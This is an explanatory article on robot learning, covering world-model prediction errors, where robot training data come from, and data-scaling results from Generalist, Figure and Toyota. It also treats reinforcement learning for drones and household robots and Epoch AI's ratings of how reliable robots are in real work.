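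The same errors would distort tests of a robot's policy. The robot succeeded in 60% of these clips, but the first world model would have given a success rate of 78%, and the second 54%. A biased model may still rank policies correctly if it overestimates their success rates equally, but it might rank a policy too highly if that policy makes the particular mistakes the model fails to predict. Guo and colleagues cite a study that tested Google's Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on Veo, a video-generation model.

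Self-driving cars need generated experience even more, because many dangerous scenes are too rare to record in large numbers and too risky to stage. A world model could generate scenes that replayed traffic, as used in NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1, can't provide, such as a cyclist who swerves when the car brakes or floodwater on a road that was dry in the recording. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams project uses Cosmos-type models to generate driving data. Developers would still have to check such scenes against real ones, because a car trained on floodwater that looks right but behaves wrongly could learn to drive into it.

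### Where predictions fail

Contact is the hardest thing to predict. A difference of a few millimetres can determine whether a finger lifts a scoop or pushes it away. Guo and colleagues found that existing world models blur moments of contact and work reliably mainly for simple pick-and-place movements. Zhang and colleagues' World Action Agent previews movements with geometry and a conventional motion planner instead of a learned model. These previews can show that the arm would hit a box, but not that an egg would slip out of the gripper. In Dao and colleagues' egg trials, the policy consistently found the egg and reached for it, but the egg sometimes slid out from between the fingers.

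Hidden objects cause a different problem. If a cereal box blocks the view of a shelf, the images fit both a cup behind it and an empty space. A video model generates one of these futures, and the robot may act on the wrong one. Remembering earlier images helps, but DreamZero's input goes back only 6.6 seconds, so the model has no record of a cup that has been out of view for longer.

Small errors also grow when a model makes each prediction from the previous one. If every step adds an error δ and multiplies the existing error by g, the error after n steps is

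eₙ = δ(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1).

If each step multiplies the existing error by g = 1.3 and adds δ = 1 millimetre, the error after ten steps is about 43 millimetres. If errors only added up (g = 1), it would be 10 millimetres. Contact tends to raise g. For example, a push slightly off-centre turns the cup, which puts the next push further off-centre.

To limit this growth, Assran and colleagues trained their model on both one-step and two-step predictions, so it learned to work from its own slightly wrong output. Real images also regularly replace the predicted ones during planning or control. This isn't possible when a policy practises entirely in generated video. Each of Guo and colleagues' generated attempts started from a real image, but the model produced everything after that, and some attempts lasted 20 seconds.

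A planner can make prediction errors worse by searching for the action sequence with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright during a fast push, the planner may choose the fast push because of that mistake. Trying more sequences gives the planner more chances to find such a mistake.

A world action model depends just as heavily on its video, even though it doesn't search. Ye and colleagues found that most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully, so they expect better video models to improve the robots' performance. But a convincing video isn't always precise enough, and they list tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key, among DreamZero's weaknesses.

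## Where robot training data come from and what more of them buys

A language model can learn from web text because it is trained to predict the next word, and the text already contains that word. A video of someone folding a towel is much less useful for training a robot because it shows the hands and the cloth, but not how hard the fingers pressed or which commands would make a gripper do the same. Few robots do varied work, so their everyday use hasn't produced a large store of commands either, and developers have to make most of their data. They need varied data because every home has different objects in different places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes simple tasks in new settings as a bigger challenge than feats of agility.

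### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in the 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that pace, collecting an equally large robot dataset would take about 100,000 years.

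The first figure is easy to check for plausibility. Someone who reads 240 words a minute without stopping reads 126 million words a year, or about 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years.

The second step is weaker because it assumes that collection never speeds up. If developers collected one year of data in the first year and then doubled the amount they collected each year, they would pass a total of 100,000 years of data in year 17. They could also pay for more data. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost $17.5 billion in wages at $20 an hour, not including the cost of the robots.

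Time is also an odd unit for comparing text with movement. In an hour, the reader covers 14,400 words. A two-armed robot that logs 14 joint and gripper positions 50 times a second produces 2.5 million numbers in that time, plus video, though most of the numbers barely differ from the ones before. It isn't clear whether a model learns more from an hour of text or an hour of robot data. A VLA also starts its robot training with a backbone that has already learned from the web.

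Generalist, a robotics start-up, claims that data no longer limit robotics. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, with more than 10,000 hours added every week. At that rate, reaching Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 1,700 years. Figure, the humanoid company, collects data far faster. Its Index dataset grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 2,100 years of video a year, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. It would reach 100,000 years in under five decades even if collection gets no faster.

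However, both companies mostly record people, whereas Goldberg was counting video paired with robot commands. They have closed part of the gap by counting recordings of people as robot data, so how useful those recordings are depends on how well human movement transfers to robots.

Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually. For the next few years, he recommends combining learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to work and can collect data on the job. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows this plan, so he has a commercial interest in it. The Robot Report describes a companion article in which roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich set out the wider dispute over whether to collect more data or rely on engineering.

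### What each source records

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Camera images and every command to the robot | Natural speed and, usually, the feel of contact | A skilled person and a robot for every hour |
| Other robots | Images and commands | How the target robot's own body moves | Converting the formats, if the data are public |
| Video of people | Objects, places and the order of actions | Forces, exact finger positions, robot commands | Little for existing video; recruiting people for new video |
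| Wearable recorders | Images and hand motion at natural speed | The robot's joints and motors | Devices and wearers, but no robots |
| Simulation | Every position and force in the simulated scene | Real friction and small deformations | Building scenes and running computers |
| Fleets at work | Images, commands and results from real jobs | Tasks the robots can't yet do | Making a robot good enough to employ |

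Teleoperation records exactly the actions a policy has to output, but operators tend to move slowly and stiffly. Generalist attributes this to delay, poor visibility and the lack of touch feedback. The company instead has people wear what *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", pincers that record small movements and images during manual work. Because the wearer already works with a two-fingered gripper, the software doesn't have to convert five-finger motion into two-finger motion.

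Ordinary video is much more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but says software can't yet recover finger and object positions from it precisely enough to train robots. Figure collects new video from more than 86,000 people a week through a phone app and wearable cameras. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, and reported that a robot had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Navigation is an easier test of such video than grasping, because a robot can be several centimetres off when it walks around a sofa.

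Simulation suits machines that walk or fly. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies, including humanoids and four-legged and six-legged robots, and ran it on real robots without further training. Handling objects is harder to simulate, because an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether a gripper holds a glass of water or drops it. Generated video can avoid some of this difficulty. In NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025), a video model produced synthetic recordings from which a humanoid learned 22 new behaviours, although people had teleoperated only one pick-and-place task in one setting. This method still depends on recordings of the real world, because the video model has to learn about the other behaviours from them.

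Robot fleets at work record real objects and mistakes. Ambi's parcel sorters gathered 22 years' worth of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. But most industrial robots repeat the same weld or coat of paint, and companies save little of the data these robots record. A fleet can also supply data only on work it already does, so Goldberg suggests expanding gradually from one skill to the next, as Ambi did from sorting parcels to stacking them.

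### Which kinds of data help

Developers usually mix these sources, a practice called co-training. The most careful comparison is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, from the Toyota Research Institute, published in the 2026 proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Their core data were 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robot, 45 of them simulated. They added 1,150 hours from 12 other robot set-ups, 2,271 hours of first-person video of people, and 50 million examples of images with text.

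| Added data | Effect on unfamiliar tasks and scenes |
|---|---|
| General images with text | Helped, most when kept in the mix throughout |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own movements | Helped, but only in a first phase of training |
| Demonstrations from other robots | Helped, mainly in the first phase |
| Video of people, with written descriptions | Helped, especially with unfamiliar objects |
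| Video of people, with movements inferred as codes | Helped only when robot data were scarce |
| The robot's own movements as tokens | No significant benefit |

None of the added kinds of data significantly changed success on tasks the robot had already learned. Four kinds helped with new tasks, and their gains were cumulative. With all four, the policy succeeded in 72.6% of attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks, which Lin and colleagues report as a 36.4% improvement over the policy without them. After further training on 200 demonstrations each of three long tasks, such as packing a string bag, the policy completed 90.2% of the work on average, counting partial credit. Policies with less preparation often failed at fine movements such as lining up a bottle cap.

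The three most useful additions all paired images with text. Even the video of people worked best after another model had described it in words. This suggests that the extra data mostly improved how the policy interpreted scenes and instructions, which casts some doubt on Generalist's and Figure's plan to learn movement itself from people. But Lin and colleagues inferred movements from ordinary video without tracking the fingers, and they list precise hand motion as future work. Generalist's devices measure motion directly, and its dataset is more than 200 times as large as Lin and colleagues' video collection.

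The result for movement tokens also seems to conflict with Physical Intelligence's knowledge insulation method, which uses such tokens to train the backbone. Scale may explain the difference. Tokens from all the robots worked significantly better than tokens from the target robot alone, so Lin and colleagues think movement tokens might help if there were much more robot data than they had. The result for data from other robots conflicts with Li and colleagues' earlier experiments, which found no consistent gain. The Toyota policies improved most when they were trained on data from the other robots first and then specialised.

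### From 40,000 demonstrations to half a million hours

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study led by Fanqi Lin at Tsinghua University, used more than 40,000 demonstrations and found that robots' performance in unfamiliar places, with unfamiliar objects, improved roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Past a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environment added very little. A developer with time for 500 demonstrations would therefore do better to spread them over many kitchens than to record them all in one. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach about 90% success in new places on each of two tasks.

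GEN-0 extended the question to far more data and many more tasks. Generalist trained models on different amounts of its recordings, trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the predicted next movement was from the recorded one. With D recordings in the first stage, the error followed

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where D_c and α are constants fitted separately for each set of tasks. The models had to be large enough to benefit. One with a billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept going.

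In blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often after Generalist trained them on only 5.6 hours of data from the task itself. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task data, so pretraining had not yet replaced the need for task data.

GEN-1, released in April 2026, needed much less of it. Generalist says that its pretraining used half a million hours from wearable devices and no robot data at all, followed by about one hour of robot data per task. The company published success rates for three tasks:

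| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first step, from no pretraining to GEN-0, is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot. The second, from GEN-0 to GEN-1, is harder to interpret because Generalist added data but also changed the training methods, let the model learn from its own attempts, and changed how it runs on the robot. Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried didn't reach 99%.

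### Figure's 30 homes

Generalist's tasks took place at prepared workstations. Figure tested whether training on data from people carries over to homes the robot has never entered. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced the results of Helix 2.5 in September 2026 and posted four hours of video. He wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area (Adcock, 2026). Figure says it collected no data in these homes and did not adjust the model between them. It had taught the robot the three tasks elsewhere, with different toys, towels and bedding.

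Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no partial credit, and counted any safety intervention as a failure. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute per toy. A folded towel passed only if its four corners lay within an inch of one another.

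The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* breaks this down into 67% for making beds, 62% for folding towels and 40% for tidying toys. A second model with the same design and the same task data, but without pretraining on Index, succeeded in 9% of trials. (Леви gives 8.3%, which makes no practical difference.)

Because only the pretraining differed, Index very probably caused most of the gain. The comparison doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining, though, since the weaker model had none. Most VLAs, including Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a backbone trained on web images and text, which would have been a stronger baseline. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate using half as much task data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure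 tested it. This is encouraging for Figure's approach, but the two models differ in more than their pretraining.

The tasks may also have been familiar from the first stage. Figure says none of them made up more than 1.9% of Index, which NOWnews puts at more than 16 million videos. If that share refers to the number of videos, up to about 300,000 could show people making beds and up to another 300,000 could show them folding towels. The result is about doing known tasks in new homes and gives little evidence about learning new tasks.

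Figure chose the homes and the tasks and ran the trials itself, although the evaluation was blind. Others in the industry say the model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too harsh if Figure's account of the trials is accurate, since a robot that had only memorised its training rooms would not have made two-thirds of the beds. Figure does not claim to have solved general humanoid robotics, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes.

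### Learning from a single demonstration

More pretraining might also reduce how many demonstrations a new task needs. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, claims to have reduced the number to one. GEN-1.5 takes in the last 30 seconds of video and movement. An operator fills 3 to 12 seconds of this input with a recording of the task, made by a person with handheld grippers or by the robot, and the model then attempts the task straight away, with no change to its parameters. Language models do the same when a user gives them one question with its answer and then asks another question.

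The robot succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. When Generalist instead gave the model ten small training updates, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), success rose to 83%. The updates changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which fits Generalist's view that the training mostly reorganises what the model has already learned.

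Generalist also gave the model two separate recordings, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking out the money, and the robot did both in sequence, adding the movements in between. In other trials, the robot needed only a recording from a simulator to do the task, though the pretraining had included no simulated data.

A general-purpose language model may not benefit from an example in the same way. GPT-6 Astra did worse on RoboDojo after receiving one demonstration from a different layout. Months of training to predict movements from earlier ones may make GEN-1.5 better at using a recording when the objects have moved.

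The 59% average is hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot would succeed with no demonstration. If a jar is the only object on the table, the robot could guess the task. Giving the model a recording of a different task in the same scene would test whether it follows the demonstration or does the obvious task. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and says skills learned this way are more brittle than trained ones.

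### What a power law in prediction error means for a finished task

A power law lets a developer estimate how much data a given improvement will take. If α is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the prediction error. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. Developers can use such estimates to justify very large investments, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. But the curve is reliable only over the measured range. Unlike the formula Waymo's researchers fitted to driving, Generalist's has no minimum error, so it implies that the error would shrink towards zero with enough data. Some error is likely to remain, however, because two people rarely fold a shirt in exactly the same way.

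A large reduction in a robot's prediction error can have little effect on how often it succeeds at a task. If a peg fits a hole with 2 millimetres to spare, reducing the robot's typical error from 10 millimetres to 5 hardly changes how often the peg goes in, while reducing it from 3 to 1.5 makes the peg go in much more often.

On long tasks, success can instead rise slowly. Figure's robot tidied all the toys in 40% of trials. With 14 toys and independent attempts, this implies a failure rate of about 6.3% per toy. If that rate fell in proportion to the prediction error, and α were 0.3, more data would have this effect:

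| Pretraining data | Failures per toy | Trials with all 14 toys tidied |
|---|---|---|
| Present amount | 6.3% | 40% |
| 10 times as much | 3.2% | 64% |
| 100 times as much | 1.6% | 80% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.8% | 89% |

Nobody has shown that failures fall in proportion to prediction error, and there are reasons for doubt. The error is averaged over a whole recording, most of which is movement through empty air, so a mistake that ruins a grasp in a tenth of a second may barely change it. Developers also measure the error along the path a person took, which leaves out the errors that build up once a robot drifts off that path.

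Squared error can penalise a good movement, because reaching around a cup on the left counts as wrong if the demonstrator went right. Generalist therefore also uses reverse KL divergence, which compares the range of movements a model might make with the recorded one. When it tested eight pretraining datasets on practical applications, the dataset that produced the highest prediction error had the best reverse KL score. A developer who chose datasets by prediction error alone would have rejected this one, but Generalist says a model with these scores can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

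## Learning from practice: reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots

A policy trained only by imitation can drift into situations that no demonstration covered. More demonstrations make the initial mistake rarer, but most show the task going well, so they contain little about how to recover. A robot can learn to recover by practising in a simulator or on real hardware.

### How small errors build up

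Suppose a policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert would reach. The task has T steps, and a bad step costs at most 1. Ross and Bagnell, of Carnegie Mellon University, proved in 2010 that the expected total cost J satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the policy may lose up to 10 steps more than the expert on a 100-step task, and up to 40 more on a 200-step task. With an error rate of 1%, the limit for 100 steps is 100, the whole task, so the formula guarantees nothing.

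The length is squared because one mistake can spoil every step after it. A task twice as long gives the robot twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil about twice as many later steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy attempts the task itself, and an expert gives the correct action for every situation it reached. Developers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. If ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, then

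J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always limit the damage to 5 steps, a policy with an error rate of one in a thousand loses at most half a step over 100 steps, and one step over 200. But if the robot drops a glass, no expert can recover from the mistake. In such cases u can be as large as T, and the limit grows with the square of the length again.

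### Training in a simulator

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert labels that DAgger needs with a score for the policy's attempts, and a simulator can run many attempts quickly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Delft University of Technology trained a racing drone with reinforcement learning in simulation.

Engineers first write a simplified model of the machine. For a drone, the model has to include propeller thrust, air drag and the delay before a motor responds. They usually run many copies of the simulation at once, often thousands. If 4,000 copies run in real time, one hour of computing produces 4,000 hours of simulated flight, or more than five months.

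At every step, each copy receives a reward. The Delft team rewarded progress around the track and subtracted points for crashing, spinning quickly or pointing the camera away from the gates. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes successful actions more likely. For each action, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A).

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A is how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ within c of 1. With c at 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective any further, which limits how much one lucky batch can change the policy.

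A policy trained in a single simulated world may come to depend on that world's mistakes. Developers therefore give each copy slightly different physics, a method called domain randomisation. If φ stands for the physical properties of one copy, the policy has to maximise the average reward over all of them:

J(π) = E_φ E[r₁ + … + r_T | π, φ].

Bahnam and colleagues varied most of the simulated drone's properties by 40% to 50%. The motors' response time is nominally 25 milliseconds, so with 40% variation it ranges from 15 to 35. If the real drone behaves like a simulated one within these ranges, the policy can fly it without further training.

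The finished network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. Separate software finds the gates in the camera images and estimates the drone's position. *SkyDreamer* (2025) tries to merge these parts by training one network to turn outlines of the gates into motor commands. According to the paper, no end-to-end method using cameras had yet combined full transfer from simulation, onboard computing and champion-level flight.

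The simulator predicted the Delft drone's lap times well but not its crashes, partly because it modelled errors in the position estimate poorly. In simulation, every network finished about 90% of its flights. On the real track, the slowest and most reliable network finished 38 of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial finished 5 of 7. Sharp turns caused both of its crashes by overloading the accelerometer. The team then programmed the drone to use predictions from its physical model whenever the accelerometer was overloaded, and it finished all three remaining flights.

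### Why walking and flying are easier than cloth, cables and fingers

A drone or a walking robot consists mostly of rigid parts, so a few dozen numbers describe it reasonably well, and randomising them in simulation can cover the likely error in each. Feedback corrects much of the remaining error. If the propellers push less than expected, the drone sinks and the policy adds power. The goal is also easy to score, because software can measure speed and detect a fall.

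The shape of a piece of cloth can't be described with just a few numbers. Even a coarse simulation of a shirt as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 coordinates. Layers slide over one another or stick, and a small change in friction can produce a different fold. It is also hard to write a formula that measures how neatly a shirt is folded. Cables also twist and snag, and changing the stiffness of a simulated cable won't help much if the simulator never produces the tangles that real cables form.

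Wider randomisation doesn't always help, and gripping is one example. To lift a full paper cup weighing 200 grams, two fingers pressing from opposite sides each need a force of about 1/μ newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and cup. That is 2 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 5 newtons if μ is 0.2. A drone can correct a thrust error within a fraction of a second, but a robot hand without a sense of touch may not detect a weak grip until the cup falls. A policy that has to succeed across this range of friction without touch will therefore learn to press with 5 newtons every time, which may crush the cup.

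### Drones against human champions

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots, winning several races against each of three human champions. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it in simulation and added data from the physical world. However, they used a motion-tracking system in a controlled hall to train part of its perception.

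The Delft drone raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 without outside positioning aids, which the organisers had banned. They supplied the drones, each with one ordinary camera and motion sensors. The Delft drone reached 28 metres a second, completed two laps in as little as 16.56 seconds, and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament.

The drone's margin in its three wins is unclear because the official results list no finishing time for any of its human opponents, or for the drone itself in the final. The pilots' failure to finish therefore contributed to at least its first two wins. But the drone was also faster than the humans who did finish, including the winner of the race between the losing semi-finalists, who took 19.14 seconds.

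A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next championship in January 2026, beating a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. The institute's drone had set the fastest lap of any autonomous drone at the event, but it hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the institute's team, told Khaleej Times that their drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after a collision, and that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from another drone could also upset it. Practice in simulation therefore helps only with situations that the simulator produces.

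Flying near other drones is one such situation. The Delft drone could not detect them, and in a four-drone race in 2025 it flew into one that it was about to lap.

### Running robots

Humanoids have improved even faster at running. At Beijing's first half-marathon for robots, in April 2025, the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and only six of about 20 teams finished. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout.

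More than 100 teams took part in the second race, on 19 April 2026. The winner, a robot from the phone maker Honor, navigated by itself and ran the 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but remote-controlled robots had their times multiplied by 1.2, which raised its result to almost 58 minutes. About 40% of the robots ran autonomously, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

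At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August, robots also ran faster than the human sprint records. Global Times reported the 400-metre time in *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) and the best 100-metre time before the final in *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026).

| Distance | Robot, 2026 | Human record |
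|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.86 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

These times depend on the robot's hardware as well as its policy, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. In Macao News' *Shenzhen’s Honor robot smashes the human world record at the Beijing half-marathon*, an Honor engineer described legs about 95 centimetres long and a powerful liquid-cooling system.

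A fast robot may also recover badly. The half-marathon winner hit a railing near the end, and people had to help it up. At the August games, a robot that had just run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds lost its balance after the finish and crashed.

### Practice on real robots

Developers can avoid the simulator's errors with cloth and cardboard by letting the robot practise on real materials. Early attempts needed a lot of practice. QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). At ten seconds per grasp, one robot would need about 67 days of non-stop practice.

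Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, from November 2025, needed only hundreds of attempts per task because it started from a vision-language-action (VLA) model that could already do much of each task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained the model on demonstrations. The robot then attempted the task, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator watched and took over when the robot made a mistake.

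The scoring rule is the same for every task. Each step costs 1 point, except that the last step costs nothing after a success and a large fixed penalty after a failure. In a successful attempt, the points still to come are therefore minus the number of steps left. A second, smaller network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. If V is its prediction, the advantage of the robot's next N steps is

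A = (points over those N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now).

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps for a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the shirt slips during those 50 steps and the new prediction is 400 instead of 200, the advantage is −150.

Amin and colleagues turn this number into a text label. If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, the training example includes the text "Advantage: positive"; otherwise, it includes "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, and learns which movements go with each label. When the robot is working, its prompt always contains the positive label.

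Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy:

π(a | positive, o) = π(a | o) × p(positive | a, o) / p(positive | o).

Suppose the robot grasps a shirt by the hem in 80% of attempts and by the shoulders in 20%. If hem grasps get the positive label a quarter of the time and shoulder grasps three-quarters of the time, a policy given that label will choose the shoulders in 43% of attempts. The company can then collect new attempts with the improved policy and repeat the process. Each round starts from the original pretrained model to keep the policy from drifting.

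PPO is harder to use here. The October 2026 survey *Physical AI* notes that methods like PPO often need a great many attempts and can be unstable with large VLAs, and it describes practice in batches as an alternative. Amin and colleagues tried a version of PPO on the same shirt-folding data, as well as a method that gives poor movements less weight instead of labelling them. With either method, the robot completed far fewer shirts per hour than it did with labels.

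### What practice changed

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and tasks completed per hour. After practice, π∗0.6 completed more than twice as many espresso and varied-laundry tasks per hour as before, and failed about half as often on both. They used button-up shirts for the varied-laundry test.

Most of this gain must have come from speed. A robot that cuts its failure rate from 20% to 10% completes only 12.5% more tasks per hour at the same speed. To double its output, it would also have to reduce the average time per attempt by 44%. Demonstrations can't easily teach speed because operators are often slow, but the scoring rule rewards every saved step.

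| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more per hour, over 90% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with an operator ready to step in | Twice as many per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Box assembly got slower after the first round and improved only after the second. The 97% is for a single orange shirt that always started in the same position, so it shows that practice can remove one fault, not that the robot folds other shirts as reliably. The company's longer runs included 13 hours of making espresso and more than two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

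The operators' corrections were less useful than DAgger's theory suggests. Amin and colleagues explain that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections don't improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They used corrections to fix large mistakes and used the robot's own attempts to refine the rest.

Work from 2026 has tried to learn more from each attempt on a real robot. π0.7, a single model, matched the specialised versions of π∗0.6, partly by learning from their recorded runs. Guo and colleagues added practice inside a learned video model. *Physical AI* warns that a policy, like a planner, can exploit such a model's errors, so developers still have to measure results on the real robot.

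### Rewards, resets and wear

π∗0.6's scoring rule avoids the need to describe a good fold in a formula, but a person has to judge every attempt. The rule also rewards only speed and success. A robot that yanks a shirt into place scores better than a gentle one unless the judges count rough handling as a failure. Hand-written rewards have the opposite weakness of specifying too much. *SkyDreamer* points out that rewarding a drone for looking at the gates builds in a human preference, and the fastest route may not require it.

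Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt. If every box attempt lasted the 10 minutes allowed in testing, one round of 960 attempts would take 160 robot-hours, and people would have to keep supplying flat sheets of cardboard. A robot could learn to reset some tasks itself, for example by crumpling a shirt it has folded, but it can't reverse others, such as making espresso. Amin and colleagues suggest that a higher-level policy might eventually plan the resets.

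Real machines also change as they practise. The Delft drone's camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after impacts and repairs. An error of 2 degrees in the assumed camera angle misplaces a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres, and the gates were 1.5 metres wide. After a crash, the team flew the drone around the track with a safer network and adjusted the assumed angle until the predicted outlines of the gates matched those in the recorded images. Robot arms change more gradually, as gripper pads wear smooth and joints loosen, so a policy may need further practice to maintain its success rate.

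The risk of damage also limits how far robots can depart from familiar movements. π∗0.6 explores only through random variation in its own movements and through human corrections, an approach Amin and colleagues call relatively naive. Labelling a good movement can make the robot use it more often, but only if the robot or a person has already tried it. Bolder exploration would find more good movements, but it would also break more equipment. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that researchers report the number of physical attempts, human interventions and safety incidents alongside the success rate.

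## How reliable robots are in factories, warehouses and homes

With practice, a robot can succeed more than 90% of the time on one task in one place. An employer also needs to know how often the robot will stop, how fast it works, what it costs and whether it will still work when the products change. Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed 14 tasks on these points in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI. For each task, they looked for the best robot of any shape, leaving out robots that follow a fixed script or that people steer. This excludes most of the industrial robots now in use.

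### Epoch AI's ratings

The report has four criteria. Reliability covers the success rate and the ways in which a robot fails, and speed is relative to a person. Cost includes practical constraints, such as needing an employee to move the robot into position. Transfer is the ability to do the task with new objects and in new places. Each task then gets one of five ratings:

| Rating | What robots have shown | Tasks |
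|---|---|---|
| Early research | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
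| Pilot | Real work in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production | Proven economic value | Picking and placing varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |

Robots already do all three navigation tasks commercially, at least in part, but only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks. Rivière and Denain say this is because navigation tolerates small position errors, involves no contact forces and transfers better from simulation.

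Warehouse picking is the exception among the manipulation tasks. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows and picks items as different as books and bags of sweets, at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that robots in such warehouses are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. But Vulcan works in a zone without people and signals for help with items it can't handle. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

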